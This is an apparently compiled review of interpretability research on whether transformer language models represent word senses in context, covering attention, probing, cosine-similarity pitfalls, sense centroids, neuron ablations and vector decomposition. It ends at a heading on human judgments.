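# Do Language Models Represent What a Token Means in Context? Evidence from Probing and Attention Visualisation

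## What it means to represent a word's meaning in context

A language model is a program that estimates the next or missing piece of a text. Most of today's models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the text and changes it step by step. Many researchers have studied whether a word's vector captures what the word means in its sentence.

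The word "bank" means the edge of a river in "She rowed to the river bank" and a place that holds money in "She took the money to the bank". The spelling is the same, so any difference in how a model represents the two meanings has to come from the surrounding words.

### From token to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word like "bank" is usually one token, while rarer words are split into pieces. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which predicts model vectors from recordings of readers' brain activity, gives the example of "corkscrew", which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". Anyone who wants a single vector for such a word has to choose which piece to take it from, and that study used the last.

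Each token in the model's vocabulary has a static embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up in a table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in both sentences. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) makes the same point about "The cat sat on the", where the initial vector for "cat" contains no information about the "The" before it.

The layers of the model then change the vector by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some position, then

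x′ = x + (output of the attention block)

x″ = x′ + (output of the feed-forward network applied to x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Only the attention block moves anything between positions, so "river" can affect the vector at "bank" by no other route. The term token vector (or hidden state) refers to the list of numbers at a token's position after a given layer. A model with 28 layers has 28 of them for a single "bank", besides the static embedding, and a claim about "the" vector of a word means little until someone names the layer.

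After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. After "She took the money to the bank", a full stop might get a high probability and "aardvark" a tiny one. To write text, the model picks a likely token, appends it and runs again.

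The attention block does the work that matters most here. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define attention as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token. The model computes the rows by multiplying each token's current vector by three matrices that it learned in training, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. A matching score is the dot product of the query at the position that receives information and the key at a position that might supply it (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). Dot products tend to grow with the vectors' number of entries, d, and very large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress, so the model divides the scores by √d. The softmax then converts them into attention weights between 0 and 1 that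 add up to 1. The values hold the content that gets passed on, and the output at "bank" is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose, for example, that in "She rowed to the river bank" the query at "bank" scores 3 against the key of "river", 1 against "rowed" and 0 against each of the other four tokens, including "bank" itself. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "river" gets a weight of about 0.75, "rowed" 0.10 and the rest just under 0.04 each. The value vector of "river" therefore makes up about three quarters of the mixture that reaches "bank". If that value vector carries something like "water's edge", the vector at "bank" moves in that direction.

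Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block, and its token vectors were 512 numbers long.

### Encoders and decoders

Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence, and every position in it could draw on every other. The decoder produced the translation one token at a time, and a mask kept each position from drawing on later ones. The mask set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turned into a weight of exactly zero.

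Many later models kept only the encoder or the decoder. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder that learned by filling in missing words from the context on both sides. The GPT models are decoders that learned to predict the next token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that most large language models are now decoders.

Encoders and decoders differ greatly in how they can represent a word's meaning. In "the bank of the river", an encoder can bring information from "river" into the vector at "bank", but a decoder cannot do so at any layer because "river" comes later. *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training* (Duan, Shang and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that adding new tokens after a token leaves its vector in a decoder unchanged. The decoder may still handle the phrase well, because the positions from "river" onwards can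 draw on both words. The resolved meaning of "bank" is then represented at those positions instead of at "bank" itself.

Experimenters can easily overlook that a decoder's vector for a word depends only on that word and the words before it. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three decoders with pairs of sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical through "bank", so a decoder computes the same vector there in both and can distinguish the two meanings only at later tokens. Another of their pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The vectors at "bank" differ in this pair, but only because the preceding words differ, since "river" and "deposit" come too late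 to affect them.

One way around the mask is to remove it, which changes how the model works. Another is to feed in the text twice, so that the second "bank" comes after the first "river". *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B, a decoder, with sentences that began alike and ended differently. When the text was given once, the vectors for the shared opening were necessarily identical, but in the repeated copy they carried information about the ending.

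Whether repetition helps with word meaning seems to depend on further training. Without retraining the models, Duan and colleagues took the vector at a word's last occurrence and found that repetition made results on ambiguous Chinese words worse. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) retrained their models on tasks such as marking the names in a text. Their best decoder with repetition averaged 83.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure (F1), compared with 78.5 for the better of two encoders. However, these tasks label words by category and do not test fine shades of meaning.

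A decoder's last layer also needs careful interpretation, because training shapes its final vector to predict the next token rather than to summarise the text so far. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) illustrates this with two sentences, one about a merger and one about a patient, that both lead up to the word "done". Just before that word, both texts have much the same likely continuation, so their final vectors can be similar even though the sentences describe quite different events. By the same reasoning, the last-layer vector at "bank" serves to predict the next token, and it needs to reflect the word's meaning only as far as that helps the prediction.

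### Which meanings count

A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary lists for a word. "Bank" is a homonym because its two senses, riverside and financial institution, are unrelated. "Mouse" is a polyseme, with related senses, since the computer device was named after the animal. Such words make good test material because, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) points out, an experimenter can vary the context while keeping the token the same.

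Dictionaries disagree about where one sense of a word ends and the next begins. WordNet, a lexical database widely used in language research, lists the bank as a building separately from the bank as an institution, while a pocket dictionary may well put both in one entry. A model whose vectors separate riversides from institutions, but not institutions from buildings, would score perfectly against the pocket dictionary and poorly against WordNet. The level of detail with which a model is judged to represent "bank" therefore depends partly on the dictionary used to test it.

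Tests also differ in how finely a model must distinguish meanings. In one of the Chinese tests that Duan and colleagues used, the model sees four sentences containing the same word and must pick the one where it means something different. To pass, it only needs to tell two meanings apart. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) includes another common task, Word-in-Context, in which the model compares a word's meaning in two sentences. Picking the right meaning from a long dictionary list requires much finer distinctions.

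### Four questions in one

"Does the model represent what 'bank' means here?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

- Is the information present in the vector, so that some method could recover the sense from it?
- Is it arranged by meaning, so that uses of "bank" with the same sense lie close together and the others further off?
- Does the model use it when it computes its output?
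- Does the model's behaviour show it, for instance in sensible continuations or correct answers about the word?

The answers can differ. If one number in a thousand-number vector records the sense of "bank" and the other 999 record grammar, position and topic, the vector contains the sense, but distances between whole vectors would hardly reflect it. The later layers might also not use that number, in which case the information is present but unused. And a decoder that continues "the bank of the river" with something about mud behaves correctly even though its vector at "bank" holds nothing about the river, which comes later.

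This report uses two terms to distinguish the first question from the third. Information is decodable if a small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict it from the model's frozen vectors. Information is causally used if removing or replacing it changes the model's output in the expected way.

### When a vector counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers call almost any internal vector a "representation", but philosophers of mind have a stricter standard. Landau and Keren (2026) explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A person might have a brain state that occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person isn't mistaken when they see the horse. An account of representation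 must allow for such errors, and one based only on correlation doesn't.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this philosophical tradition into three criteria for representation in language models. A set of vectors represents a property, such as the sense of a word, if the vectors carry information about it (Information), the model uses that information to perform its task (Use), and a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). Harding gives a test for each criterion.

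The test for Information is whether a probe succeeds on examples it did not see in training. Success guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the vectors and the property, which means that knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about, for example, which sense of "bank" is meant.

Showing that a model uses the information in a vector requires an ablation, an intervention that removes that information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the vector, so no probe that plausibly approximates them should be able to recover the information after the ablation. The ablation should also leave other properties intact, and any drop in the model's performance should take the expected form. Harding gives the example of a model that, after the words "the man with the children", puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". Erasing the information about singular and plural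 should make the two words about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, which is still singular, that would not be evidence that it uses number. Harding treats this procedure as an ideal that experiments approach to varying degrees, since no one can train every possible probe or check every other property.

The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction, starting from the model's mistakes. Suppose that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher would push the word's vector towards "noun" and see whether the judgment improves. With "bank", one would look for a sentence about fishing that the model continues by mentioning cashiers, shift the vector towards the riverside sense, and check whether the model stops mentioning them.

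In *Representation in large language models* (January 2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman objects to this last criterion. Harding includes misrepresentation on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without the procedure that uses it. A person who holds a correct map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect one. Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation out. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

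The highway map is a problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not improve the driving, so the test implies that the map misrepresents nothing, even though most of it is wrong. Harding could answer that the test applies to one task at a time, and that the errors don't count for highway driving. Yetman replies that a map ought to explain a person's journeys all over the city, not just a single route. But the example is a much weaker objection to the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. A map with wrong side streets is clearly in error, and Harding already allows that an incorrect representation does not always hurt performance.

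The dispute makes fairly little difference to research on word meaning, because both accounts require information and a causal role. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for saying that a model has beliefs, also includes close counterparts of Information and Use, and it calls Misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

A probe alone can meet only the Information criterion. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its vectors could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the vectors might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and worked out the board itself. Similarly, if the vector for "bank" merely kept a copy of the nearby word "river", a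 probe could still answer "riverside" every time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between forming a representation and using it, and holds that probing alone cannot establish use. A probe cannot establish misrepresentation either. If it reads "money" from a sentence about a river, either the model or the probe may be wrong, and only changing the vector and observing the output can show which.

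## Distances between vectors of the same word in different sentences

If a model arranges its vectors by meaning, the vectors for two uses of "bank" about money should be closer together than the vectors for one use about money and one about a river. We can check this without a probe, using only the vectors and a measure of distance. Most studies use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

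These distances are hard to interpret. Two vectors can be similar because the words mean the same thing, or because they share a spelling, a grammatical role or a place in the sentence.

### What the vector holds before any context

All uses of "bank" start from one static embedding, so the distance between them begins at zero. Static embeddings already hold a good deal of meaning, as Grindrod and Grindrod found in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025). They used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the 50,265 static embeddings of RoBERTa, an encoder closely modelled on BERT, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. They read through the clusters and set aside 74, most of which held only symbols and word fragments. Another 67 clearly grouped words by meaning. One had "smell", "scent" and "aroma" near its centre, and another had "mother", "father" and "dad". Many clusters also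 followed spelling or grammar, such as those of words ending in "-ed".

To check this reading, Grindrod and Grindrod used published ratings in which people had scored thousands of words for pleasantness, concreteness and three other qualities. In a cluster of 340 words around "horrible" and "terrible", 79% fell in the three lowest of eight bands for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all the rated words. Seventy-three of the 200 clusters had a mix of ratings on at least one of the five scales that random groups of the same size would almost never produce. They caution that the words in a cluster may be grouped by some other property that correlates with the rating.

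The results are strong evidence that a static embedding carries some meaning of its own. This makes distances harder to compare. The model uses the same static embedding of "bank" for both senses, so that embedding may contain information about both money and rivers before the model has read the sentence. The vectors for two uses of "bank" could then share more than information about spelling, even when the senses differ.

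### How far context moves the vector

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another. The study covered BERT, the decoder GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. Its sentences contained the same words in different surroundings. The word "dog", for example, appeared in one sentence about an animal running along a road and in another about an animal with bacon on its back. For each word and layer, Ethayarajh computed the self-similarity, which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of uses:

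SelfSim(w) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of different uses i and j

A word whose vector never changes has a self-similarity of 1. A value such as 0.95 is hard to interpret on its own, however, because in nearly all layers of these models the vectors of all words point in roughly similar directions. In GPT-2, two words picked at random had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 is less like itself than it is like an arbitrary other word. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words:

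corrected SelfSim(w) = SelfSim(w) − average cosine similarity of random words

After this correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, so context changes a word's vector a great deal.

Much of the difference between a word's vectors has little to do with its senses. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they don't have distinct senses as "bank" does. They appear in a huge variety of contexts, and Ethayarajh concluded that this variety, more than a word's number of meanings, makes its vectors differ.

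Ethayarajh tested whether each vector simply takes on the general topic of its sentence by comparing the vectors of the words in a sentence with their average. In ELMo, words in the same sentence grew more alike in the upper layers. In BERT they grew less alike, though they remained more alike than random words, and in GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words. So at least in the two transformers, a word's vector changes between sentences in ways more specific to that word than a shared topic would explain.

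The study's best-known figure concerns how well a single fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's uses. Ethayarajh put the vectors of one word's uses into a matrix and took its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the vectors lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share along the best single direction is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

After a correction like the one for self-similarity, this share averaged less than 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual vectors, and that the models do not simply pick from a few fixed sense vectors for each word.

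The other 95% covers everything that context contributes, including grammar, position and, in a decoder, whatever helps to predict the next token, so not all of it is meaning.

The 5% figure also seems to measure something narrower than the formula suggests. For vectors of equal length, the share in the formula is at least their average cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, that average was already about 0.6 for random words and higher for uses of the same word, so the uncorrected share should have been above 60%, but Ethayarajh reports about 30%. The calculation probably first subtracted the word's average vector, as software for principal component analysis normally does. In that case, the 5% describes only how the uses spread out around their average.

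Subtracting the average vector first can greatly change the result. Suppose a word has 100 uses, and each vector has 10 as its first coordinate, either 1 or -1 in one of fifty others, and zeros elsewhere, with each combination occurring once. Any two uses have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The formula as written gives 99%, because nearly all of each vector lies along the first coordinate. After the average is subtracted, what remains is spread evenly over fifty directions, so the best single direction covers only 2%. A figure below 5% is therefore compatible with almost identical vectors.

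### A few large coordinates can swamp the rest

Another weakness of cosine similarity is that one large coordinate can dominate it. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000 and each has length √10,001, so their similarity is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. If the second and third coordinates encoded whether "bank" meant a riverside or an institution, the full vectors for the two meanings would still have a similarity close to 1.

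Real models have coordinates like this, which Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. They found that a few of these dimensions dominate similarity measures, and that their values depend heavily on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. Elsewhere in the text, the averages were 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. An experimenter who compared sentences beginning with "Bank" would find the word's vectors almost identical and might wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish the word's senses.

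Ethayarajh's correction does not solve this problem because it subtracts the same constant from every similarity, so the differences between similarities still come mostly from the large coordinates. A better remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across many tokens, so that all coordinates vary on the same scale.

### Whether uses with the same sense lie together

Early evidence that a word's vectors cluster by meaning came from plots. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Reif, Coenen and colleagues (2019) built a tool that retrieved 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word, ran them through BERT and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, each for a different meaning, and within one cluster the vectors were arranged along a gradient by the number of people dying. *Multi-Sense Embeddings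 for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repeats the exercise with 5,000 uses of "novel", which can mean a book or something new, in a newer encoder, DeBERTa-v3. It concludes that clustering can capture a word's meanings.

Maps of these vectors can mislead because they squeeze hundreds of dimensions into two. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring separation in the full space and using the map only as an illustration. It also recommends choosing the senses in advance, so that nobody can pick the grouping that looks cleanest.

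A stricter test is to predict the sense of a new use from its distance to labelled ones. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, assigned each use the sense of its nearest labelled neighbours. The most detailed recent study, by Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, instead compares each use with the average of each sense. The procedure has three steps:

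1. Collect at least five labelled examples of each sense of a word, run them through the model and take the word's vector at one layer.
2. Average the vectors of each sense to get its centroid.
3. Take a new use of the word and choose the sense whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it.

Averaging helps because differences between sentences partly cancel out, while what the uses of a sense share remains. Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, found that three sentences per sense worked nearly as well as more.

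Teglia and colleagues tested four types of encoder on SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled words with WordNet senses. DeBERTa-v3 did best. Its results, with the average similarity between uses of the same word, were as follows:

| Layer | Score (F1, out of 100) | Similarity, same sense | Similarity, different senses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.03 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
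| 4 | 68.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 71.05 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 12 (output) | 55.15 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The middle layers scored about 15 points higher than the output layer, even though their vectors for same-sense uses of a word were much less similar to each other. How well a layer represents senses should therefore be judged by how much more similar same-sense uses are than different-sense uses, not by the similarity of same-sense uses alone.

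DeBERTa-v3's large drop at the output is specific to its training. It learned to detect which tokens in a text had been replaced, and its last layer serves that task. BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words, did best in layers 9 to 11, and the uncased version of BERT lost only about one point between its best layer and its output. But some late decline seems common. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) found that final layers resemble the first layers more than they resemble the middle ones, where correct and incorrect senses differ most. Scott and colleagues' study of decoders also found that the senses move closer together again in late layers.

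*Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that the average difference between same-sense and different-sense similarity was about zero in the models it examined, and that the uses of "document" lay close together whatever the sense. A small average difference does not rule out useful information, because the centroid test compares only the possible senses of one word, and a slight but consistent difference is enough to choose correctly. Large coordinates shared by the vectors also squeeze all cosine similarities into a narrow range, which makes real differences look tiny.

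Scores also depend heavily on the choice of examples. DeBERTa-v3 scored about 90 on sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, almost 20 points higher than on SemCor. The number of senses per word does not explain the gap, since the averages were similar (2.93 and 2.82), and the gap remained when Teglia and colleagues used five examples for every sense. They attribute it to the dictionary's examples being more uniform within each sense. Their supporting figures look odd, since they put the similarity between different senses at only 0.26 in the first layer, where uses of the same word should still be much alike. Still, it is plausible that sentences chosen to illustrate a sense make it easier to recognise.

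Coarse distinctions, such as those between the unrelated meanings of a homonym, are easier still. Teglia and colleagues cite work by Proietti and colleagues in which models told these meanings apart with up to 95% accuracy. It is harder to judge how well models represent rare senses, because the centroid study left out any sense with fewer than five examples. In *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (Gessler and Schneider, 2021), models differed in how well they captured rare senses, and neither their design nor their scores on other language tasks explained the differences well.

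### Finding senses without labels

The centroid method needs labelled examples. If senses formed distinct clumps, an algorithm could find them without labels. Researchers call this task word sense induction, and Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025) conclude in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* that current methods do it poorly.

They objected that earlier test sets contained too many ambiguous words. In ordinary text, many words appear in only one sense, and a good method should keep their uses together. So they drew nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor in natural proportions and compared several methods with the crude strategy of putting all uses of a word into one cluster.

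Putting all uses of a word in one cluster is hard to beat because of how the clusters are scored. Each use has a precision, which is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and a recall, which is the share of the uses with that sense that are in its cluster. Suppose a word has nine uses in one sense and one in another. A single cluster has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.9 for each of the nine uses and 0.1 for the tenth, or 0.82 on average, and the combined score is 0.90. An algorithm that wrongly splits the nine uses can easily score lower.

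On the final test, the single cluster scored 74.4 and the best method without labels, which grouped BERT's vectors, scored 74.0. The only method to beat the single cluster scored 76.0 and used the online dictionary Wiktionary, including its count of senses for each word. GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, scored 66.9 when asked to sort the sentences in the development data, where the single cluster scored 73.6. Newer models may do better, but Mosolova and colleagues did not test them.

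This doesn't contradict the centroid results, even though both studies used SemCor. Labelled examples give a method the number of senses and let it average out variation unrelated to sense. When a method has no labels, the most obvious groups in the vectors may follow topic or grammar instead. The vectors contain information about sense but are not organised mainly by it.

### Sharing a word or sharing a meaning

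In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), Ait Hou and Hwa compared the effects of word and meaning directly. They examined neurons, which are the individual numbers inside the feed-forward network of each layer, at the position of the word. Their material consisted of 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two clearly different senses, and they formed four kinds of sentence pairs:

- the same word with the same meaning
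- the same word with different meanings
- different words with the same meaning (synonyms)
- different words with different meanings

In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier. To express the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the full range between the most and least similar kinds of pairs:

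R = (same word, different meaning − synonyms) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

For LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, a difference of 0.041. Since R was 0.45, the full range must have been about 0.041/0.45, or 0.091.

If word and meaning contribute separately, we can estimate how much each adds to the similarity of an unrelated pair. Sharing only the word adds W, sharing only the meaning adds M, and sharing both adds W + M. Since W − M is 0.041 and W + M is 0.091, W is about 0.066 and M is about 0.025. Sharing a word therefore had between two and three times the effect of sharing a meaning. R would be 0 if the two effects were equal and 1 if only the word mattered.

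The word itself has less effect in deeper layers. R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last in GPT-2, and from 0.91 to 0.26 in LLaMA-2-13B. Static embeddings alone give an R of about 0.7 to 0.9. Two uses of the same word always have a similarity of 1 in static embeddings, so R can be below 1 only because synonyms are more alike than unrelated words. This is consistent with the meaningful clusters in RoBERTa.

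Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit this similarity, since the decoders' first layers had slightly higher values than the static embeddings (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2). But the two encoders' first layers had lower values, and later layers were far lower in every model. Each layer adds to a running sum that begins with the static embedding, so much of the word's effect could be what remains of that embedding. The embedding also holds meaning, so some of what they count as word form may be meaning that context has not yet narrowed down. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that neurons active for both senses probably represent the word before the model has distinguished between them.

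### Whether imperfect synonyms exaggerate the effect

The comparison is slightly uneven because two uses of "bank" are spelled identically, but synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. WordNet lists "buy" and "purchase" as synonyms, for example, but they differ in tone and in the words people usually use with them. Any such difference lowers the similarity of synonyms and raises R. Synonyms also start with different vectors, which the models have to bring closer together. *Lost in Context?* (2022) found similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.7 in the bottom layers for different words used in the same sense.

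In one of two checks, Ait Hou and Hwa computed a version of the ratio that leaves out synonyms and measures how much similarity remains when the word stays the same but its meaning changes. This version changed across the layers in the same way as the original, which confirms that the word's influence declines with depth. It is weaker evidence of how that influence compares with the influence of meaning.

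They also report that word and meaning barely interact, with an interaction term below 0.04 in every model. Poor synonyms should increase this term, because a shared meaning would then add less similarity between different words than between uses of one word. Whether 0.04 is small depends on the model. In GPT-2, adding 0.04 to the similarity of synonyms would reduce the gap from 0.119 to 0.079, so the word would still matter more. In LLaMA-2-70B, it would raise their similarity from 0.076 to 0.116 and leave almost no gap. The true interaction in that model may be much smaller than 0.04, but imperfect synonyms could account for a good part of its result.

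### Neurons and features that separate senses

If the similarity between vectors depends mostly on the word rather than its sense, the information about sense may be in a small part of the network. To look for it, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the difference between each neuron's average activity for a word's two senses, then divided it by the typical variation within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2. In GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

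A probe trained on the sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 identified the correct sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for randomly chosen neurons and 41.9% for sense-blind neurons. Probes on all three groups identified which word was present with roughly 85% accuracy. The differences in sense accuracy are probably exaggerated, because the neurons were selected using the same sense labels that the probe then had to predict.

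A second test suggests this. On 20 ambiguous nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, with a looser definition of selective, the selective neurons reached 89.8% and the supposedly non-selective ones still reached 83.6%. A neuron whose activation differs only slightly between senses is nearly useless alone, but many such neurons together can identify the sense quite well.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons. They ablated selected neurons by replacing their activity at the word's position with its average, then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. Ablating neurons selective for a word's first sense raised perplexity by 0.55 in sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 in sentences with the other. Ablating neurons selective for the second sense raised it by 2.62 in the matching sentences and by 0.10 in the others. Ablating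 sense-blind neurons had little effect. A related test checked whether the model favoured words that fit the right sense. Accuracy fell from 73% to 65% when they ablated the selective neurons, and by less than 1 percentage point when they ablated the sense-blind ones.

This is some evidence of causal use, but the effects are small and uneven. In sentences with the first sense, ablating random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from ablating the neurons selective for that sense. The result for the second sense is much more convincing.

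Many researchers hope sparse autoencoders will give them cleaner units than neurons. These separate networks learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the features active for ambiguous words in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M were about equally active for both senses. Increasing the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder from 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference.

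One of these features was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that is active this often can hardly identify a particular word, so it is a better example of a feature without a clear meaning than of one that represents word form, which is Ait Hou and Hwa's interpretation.

The word's influence may be confined to a few directions. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activity of a word's synonyms from that of the word, found the main directions in these differences and removed 20 of them. R fell from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. This result needs confirmation, because the reported changes in the underlying similarities would widen the gap between word and meaning, but the same table shows the gap narrowing.

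### Splitting a vector into parts

Cosine similarity gives one number for everything two vectors have in common. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, instead split the token vectors themselves into parts. They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word and class they averaged the vectors over many sentences and wrote the result as

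average for a word in a class = overall average + word part + class part + word-in-class part

The word part is what "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb have in common. The class part is what "walk" as a verb shares with other verbs, and the word-in-class part is what is specific to "walk" as a verb.

In a made-up example with a single coordinate, the average is 5 for "walk" as a noun and 9 as a verb, and 1 for "run" as a noun and 3 as a verb. The overall average is 4.5. The average for "walk" is 7, so its word part is 2.5. The average for verbs is 6, so the verb part is 1.5. The overall average and these two parts add up to 8.5. The actual average for "walk" as a verb is 9, so its word-in-class part is 0.5.

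With a limited number of sentences, chance differences could look like a word-in-class part. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves and counted only what the halves had in common. They also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to keep rogue dimensions from dominating.

They applied the method to six decoders with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using the noun-verb distinction and the distinction between subjects and objects. In the last layer, the parts accounted for the following shares of the variation between token vectors:

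| Part | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class | 1–3% |
| Word in class | 2–8% |
| Remaining context | 56–72% |

The word-in-class part is small but informative. Even after the word part and the class part were removed, a probe could distinguish noun uses of a word from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The vector of the preceding token predicted only 8–21% of the word-in-class part, so most of it depends on the word as well as its surroundings. Some of it may be a by-product of how neural networks learn, because small networks trained on artificial languages developed a slight word-in-class part even when the language had no word-in-class structure.

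None of these parts corresponds to word sense. Sense sometimes varies with word class, as with "watch", which means a timepiece as a noun and to look at something as a verb. But both senses of "bank" are usually nouns, so the difference between them is counted in the remaining context, along with topic, position and predictions about the next word.

The 19–38% for the word and Ethayarajh's figure of less than 5% are shares of different things, which may be why Ethayarajh's figure seems to conflict both with that range and with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning. Houghton and colleagues measured how much of the variation between vectors of many words disappears once one knows which word each vector belongs to. Ethayarajh looked at the uses of one word at a time. If the calculation first subtracted that word's average vector, it removed the part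 common to all the word's uses, and the figure means only that the remaining differences between uses do not run along a single direction. A word's vectors can then have a large constant part and still produce Ethayarajh's figure, as the example with 100 uses shows.

Even when a large part of a word's vector is the same in every sentence, the rest can still distinguish the word's senses. In layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3, two uses of a word with different senses had an average similarity of 0.48, only 0.13 lower than two uses with the same sense. Choosing the sense with the nearest centroid was still correct about 71% of the time.

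## Comparison with human judgments of word meaning

Dictionary labels record only whether two uses of a word have the same sense. People can also judge how close two meanings are. Most would say that the meanings of "chicken" in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are closer than those of "bat" in "fruit bat" and "baseball bat". If the distances between a model's vectors reflect meaning, they should correlate with these judgments. Researchers can also ask a chatbot what a word means in a sentence and compare its answer with a person's.

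### Ratings of how related two uses are

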